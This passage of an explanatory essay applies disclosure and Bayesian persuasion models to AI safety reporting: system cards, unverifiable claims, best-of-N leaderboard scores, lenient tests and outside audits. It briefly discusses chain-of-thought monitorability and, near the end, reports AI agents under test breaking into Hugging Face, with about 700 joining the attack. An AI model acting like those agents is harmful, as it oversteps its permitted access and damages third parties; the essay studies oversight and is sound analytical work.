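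A developer's past habits also affect what its silence means. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post, notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own system card, although the related GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. The post argues that OpenAI probably ran no safety evaluations on the Pro version. But a correction to the post adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. When a company routinely omits the card, its absence reveals little about any one model, though the habit itself may be a reason for concern.

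An omission is more suspicious when the developer used to report the item, because readers know the developer can produce the information. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. It also concluded that the card understated how serious some declines in safety were.

Developers also publish bad news. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what developers disclose about how well a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. The disclosures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a notable decline on this measure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish such results, but Anthropic defines the underlying concepts differently, which makes comparisons harder. This candor could be explained by unraveling,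 since a developer with middling results gains by showing that its results are no worse, or by a sincere wish to inform.

Pressure to disclose test results can discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that a seller may avoid testing its product so that nobody can demand the results. A rule that requires developers to publish every safety test, but not to run any, would give them the same incentive.

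### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Unraveling also requires that the receiver can verify what the sender discloses. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury audited 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility, using only the information released with them. About 13 claims, or 21 percent, were directly verifiable. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation.

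Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Its sample of 61 claims is small, and even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 33 percent. A different rubric could also give a different result, and a claim that fails this one may still be true.

A larger audit supports the same conclusion. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports on a three-point scale and found 38.1 percent well supported. Only 26.3 percent of the safety claims were well supported, and 28.1 percent of them had no support. Mahule's percentage for all claims is not comparable with Chaudhury's, because Mahule measured support and Chaudhury measured whether an outsider could reproduce the result.

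A claim that outsiders cannot check is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure, even if it is a precise figure in a table. Its credibility depends on what the developer would lose if someone exposed it as false, including any legal penalty.

### Reporting the best of many results

A developer can also mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to show. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of data but the customer can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable. The customer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported, and so is not systematically fooled.

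This defense works only if the customer knows N. Suppose a safe system passes a test 90 percent of the time, an unsafe one passes 20 percent of the time, and repeated runs are independent. The developer runs the test several times and shows the regulator a single pass.

| Number of runs | Chance that a safe system passes at least once | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Probability of safety after one reported pass |
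|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the regulator should approve if it knows the developer ran the test once or twice and refuse if it knows the developer ran it three times or more. If it thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely, the probability of safety is about 0.43 and it refuses. It then refuses even a developer that passed its only run, because the developer cannot prove there were no others. If the regulator instead assumes a single run, it will approve a developer that ran the test ten times. Milgrom's main model avoids this problem by letting the customer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested making N uncertain and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

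Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. In their simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

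Some of that gain may be real, since a company that tests ten versions can find one that is actually better. The rest is luck, and readers of the leaderboard cannot separate the two. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. It recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, so that readers would know how many versions a company tested to get a published score.

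Without that number, no fixed discount is correct. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could be before luck might explain a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because nearly identical versions provide fewer chances for a lucky high score. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

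They then examined 394 claims on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version, so hidden selection is a serious problem mainly for the few larger leads.

### Warnings of danger

A developer that wants its rivals to slow down gains by making AI look more dangerous, so it is tempted to hide reassuring evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

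In the model, each lab is so afraid of losing its place in the race that it sets its threshold for action too high, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Selective disclosure makes the problem worse. A lab that selects evidence to make a warning sound more severe gives its rival a reason to distrust the evidence it shares, so a true warning may have no effect.

An alarming result is strong evidence if the lab ran one test, but weak evidence if it could have run ten and shown only the worst. The model implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab that wants its rival to believe a warning should therefore share the test so the rival can run it on its own models.

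## Bayesian persuasion: choosing the test before knowing the result

A developer often decides how to test a system before it knows what the test will show. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can influence the receiver only through this choice of test. The sender chooses without knowing the state, and the receiver sees both the test and its result, whatever it is. Economists call the sender's ability to bind itself in this way *commitment*.

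### The developer's best test

The developer could choose a perfect test, which passes every safe system and fails every unsafe one. The regulator would then approve 30 percent of systems. The developer can double this figure with a worse test, which passes every safe system but also passes an unsafe one with probability 3/7. The chance of a pass is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of the systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the regulator's probability of safety to 0.5, just enough for approval. A fail lowers it to 0, because only unsafe systems fail. The regulator approves 60 percent of all systems, even though it knows that 70 percent are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to win approval.

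A lenient pass mark can produce such a test. Suppose safe systems score from 40 to 100 and unsafe ones from 0 to 70, with every score in each range equally likely. If the pass mark is 40, all safe systems pass and so do 3/7 of the unsafe ones. The regulator learns only whether the system passed.

The regulator gains nothing from this test. It correctly approves the 30 percent of systems that are safe and correctly refuses the 40 percent that are unsafe and fail, so it is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if it had refused every system without a test. Only its mistakes change, from refusing all the safe systems to approving some unsafe ones. If approving an unsafe system were worse than refusing a safe one, the regulator would demand a probability of safety above 0.5, and the developer would have to choose a stricter test.

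The result also doesn't depend on the regulator approving the system when the probability of safety is exactly 0.5. If the test passes unsafe systems 42 percent of the time instead of 3/7 (about 43 percent), a pass raises the probability of safety to just over 0.5 and the approval rate is still 59 percent.

### Why 0.6 is the maximum

As with cheap talk, the posteriors must average to the prior, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, because every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. The regulator approves only if the posterior is at least 0.5, so if approval has probability a, approvals contribute at least 0.5a to the average. The average is 0.3, so a can be at most 0.6.

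A graph gives the same answer and also works for more complicated payoffs. The horizontal axis shows the regulator's probability of safety, μ, and the vertical axis shows the developer's payoff, which is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A test with two results splits the prior into a lower posterior and a higher one. A straight line connects the points on the graph at these two posteriors, and its height at the prior is the developer's expected payoff.

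The developer therefore wants the line that is highest at 0.3. It runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so its height is 2μ, which is 0.6 at the prior. Repeating this for every prior gives the *concave closure* of the payoff, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff. Here the closure is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond. The developer gains from a test wherever the closure is above the payoff, so at any prior between 0 and 0.5. At a prior of 0.6, the developer already has approval, and a test could only put that at risk.

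*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that when a sender's preferences do not depend on the state, cheap talk allows only flat lines, where both messages bring the sender the same payoff. No flat line reaches above 0 at a prior of 0.3, so cheap talk yields 0 here, and commitment raises the sender's payoff by the full 0.6.

Commitment adds less when talk alone helps the sender. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a lawmaker can pass one of two reforms or neither. One reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 3/4 sure it is good. A think tank gains 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does. It recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and also one third of the time when it is not. With commitment, the lawmaker can follow every recommendation, and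 the think tank's average payoff is 5/3. Without commitment, the think tank would always recommend the second reform if the lawmaker followed every recommendation. The lawmaker therefore follows a recommendation of the second reform only half the time, which lowers the think tank's average payoff to 1.

### What commitment prevents

The developer gains from the 3/7 test because it cannot change the report. If it could report a pass when its system failed, it would, so its report would be cheap talk and would win no approvals. The developer also has no reason to run further tests, because a pass wins approval and a fail makes the regulator certain that the system is unsafe.

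Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real examples of commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no form of communication can give the sender a larger gain than full commitment, so 0.6 is the most the developer can achieve in the approval example.

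Commitment may be incomplete. Suppose the developer announces a test, but the official result reaches the regulator only with probability ρ. Otherwise the developer, which by then knows the state, secretly chooses what to report, and it always reports a pass. Its most convincing option is to announce a perfect test. An unsafe system then gets a reported pass with probability 1 − ρ, and the posterior after a pass is

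0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − ρ)).

This is at least 0.5 only if 0.7(1 − ρ) is at most 0.3, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that level, even a perfect test persuades nobody, and the developer gets 0.

When ρ is above 4/7, the developer gets the full 0.6, because it can adjust the announced test to allow for its own interference. At ρ = 0.8, it announces a test that passes unsafe systems with probability 2/7, and the false reports bring the overall pass rate for unsafe systems back up to 3/7. A small loss of credibility therefore makes no difference to the developer unless it takes ρ below 4/7, in which case the developer gets nothing.

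A less credible sender can be better for the receiver. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a political leader who wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it believes the probability is below 1/4, and 1 in between. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report that leaves the firm believing the probability is either 3/4 or 1/4. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

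If the leader can dictate the report one third of the time, the vague version no longer persuades the firm to invest 2. The leader then orders a fully accurate report, average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent, the most the leader can get is an investment of 1. The regulator in the approval example does not benefit in the way the firm does, because it is right 70 percent of the time whatever ρ is.

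### Choosing what to learn, then disclosing it

The developer does not have to promise to publish its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a sender that chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately, and can then withhold it but not misstate it. The possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. The regulator knows that the developer ran the 3/7 test, so it treats silence as a fail. *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) develops this unraveling argument for senders that choose what to learn.

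The developer got only 0.3 under verifiable disclosure, when it already knew whether its system was safe. It gets 0.6 here because a developer that has run only the lenient test doesn't know whether a system that passed is safe, so its silence on that point reveals nothing.

The developer may also choose its test in secret. Escudé (2024) finds in *Covert Learning and Disclosure* that the sender can still get the full-commitment payoff if it can always prove that its evidence is no weaker than it claims. A developer that may have run a test ten times and shown one pass cannot prove this. Escudé also finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive good news is verifiable. A pass on the 3/7 test is not conclusive, so the developer cannot prove it and the test is useless to it. The developer runs a perfect test instead, and the regulator always decides correctly.

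### Whether people use commitment well

Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior for red was 1/3. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

The sender first announced a reporting rule, such as "always say red if the ball is red, and half the time if it is blue". The sender then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The announced rule produced the message with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the treatment. In three of the six treatments, senders could say anything. In the other three, messages were verifiable, so senders could only name the true color or say nothing. Each session lasted 25 rounds, with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

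The table shows the informativeness of the senders' messages, defined as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that someone applying Bayes' rule perfectly would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the color.

| Probability that the announced rule applies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
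| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Commitment should make unverifiable messages more informative, because the sender can no longer say "red" every time, but verifiable messages less informative, because a committed sender can hide good news. With verifiable messages, the sender's best rule is to stay silent whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, so that red and blue are equally likely after silence. Informativeness moved in the predicted direction in both cases. When the prior probability of red is 1/3, the commitment threshold for unverifiable messages is 1/2. The results at commitment levels of 0.2 and 0.8 fit this, although three levels are too few to locate the threshold.

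At full commitment, however, the predicted informativeness was 0.50 whether or not messages were verifiable. The observed informativeness was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *commitment blindness*, in which a sender with commitment behaves as if they had none. A sender without commitment would naturally say "red" every time if messages are unverifiable and report every red ball if they are verifiable. At a commitment level of 0.8, 30 percent of senders' strategies in the unverifiable treatment and 33 percent in the verifiable one followed this pattern. An aversion to lying cannot explain the gap, because it would have made unverifiable messages more informative than predicted.

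A statistical model that allows for different kinds of senders and for random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers took the model's set of strategies from the same data.

Most receivers also became gradually more willing to guess red as the evidence for it got stronger, rather than switching sharply from blue when the probability of red reached one half. A sender would therefore have earned most with a rule more informative than the theoretical optimum. A developer facing a human regulator would probably also do better with a test somewhat stricter than the 3/7 test.

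### Honest tests and informative tests of AI systems

The developer publishes the design of the 3/7 test and reports every result correctly, yet the regulator decides no better than it would have without the test. An AI developer can likewise tell the truth about its safety evaluations after choosing ones that many unsafe systems would pass. To judge a reported pass, the reader needs to know how often an unsafe system would pass the same evaluation.

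The pass mark therefore matters as much as the honesty of the report. In the example with test scores, a regulator that could set the mark would raise it from 40 to 70. Half of the safe systems and none of the unsafe ones would then pass. Approvals would fall from 60 to 15 percent of systems, and the regulator would be right 85 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. If the developer published exact scores instead of a pass or a fail, the regulator would make the same decisions as with a mark of 70, because a system scoring between 40 and 70 has only a 1/3 probability of being safe.

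A regulator that lets the developer choose the test can still announce a stricter standard, if it can commit to it. Suppose it will approve a system only when the probability of safety is at least 0.9. The developer's best test then passes about 5 percent of unsafe systems, and the regulator approves a third of all systems and makes the right decision on 97 percent of them overall. But a developer could offer a test that raises the probability to only 0.8, and the regulator would then be tempted to approve anyway.

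A developer that registers its test, pass mark and number of runs before it starts cannot change the pass mark after seeing the score or leave out runs that went badly. But it can still choose a test that favors it, such as the 3/7 test. Knowing the questions in advance also lets a developer train its system on them, so an evaluator may want to fix the questions beforehand but keep them private.

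AI developers usually know something about a system before they choose how to evaluate it, whereas the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model has no private information. A developer's choice of test can therefore be evidence about the system. If a reliable strict test exists, a developer confident that its system is safe loses nothing by choosing it, so the regulator can treat the choice of a lenient test as a bad sign. This inference is weaker if the strict test often fails systems that are safe.

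### The terms of outside evaluations

An outside evaluator can choose the test and report the result in place of the developer, but often doesn't fully control either. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts written for each assessment, so the public rarely sees the terms. A developer can also submit its best-behaved system and leave riskier ones out.

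Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of checking the approach the company chose. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favorable auditor. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a study of one system that lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says, and the highest is continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, they thought only the lowest level could be achieved immediately and the top two were not yet feasible. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI, which would benefit from more auditing, but the recommendation that auditors choose the criteria also follows from the Bayesian persuasion model.

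METR, one of these organizations, lists 15 model evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. For most other leading models, an evaluator needs the developer's consent to get more than ordinary public access.

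METR has published the terms of one recent investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

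OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms, and it stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement addresses the problem of silence, because readers don't have to guess whether a redaction hides the worst. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing.

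These terms fall between full commitment and ordinary disclosure. OpenAI agreed to the scope after the break-in, when its own inquiry was already under way, so it probably knew more than a sender choosing a test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. But it could not write the findings itself, and they were unflattering. One was that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. According to Redwood Research, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but readers can learn little from it about whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop the next attack.
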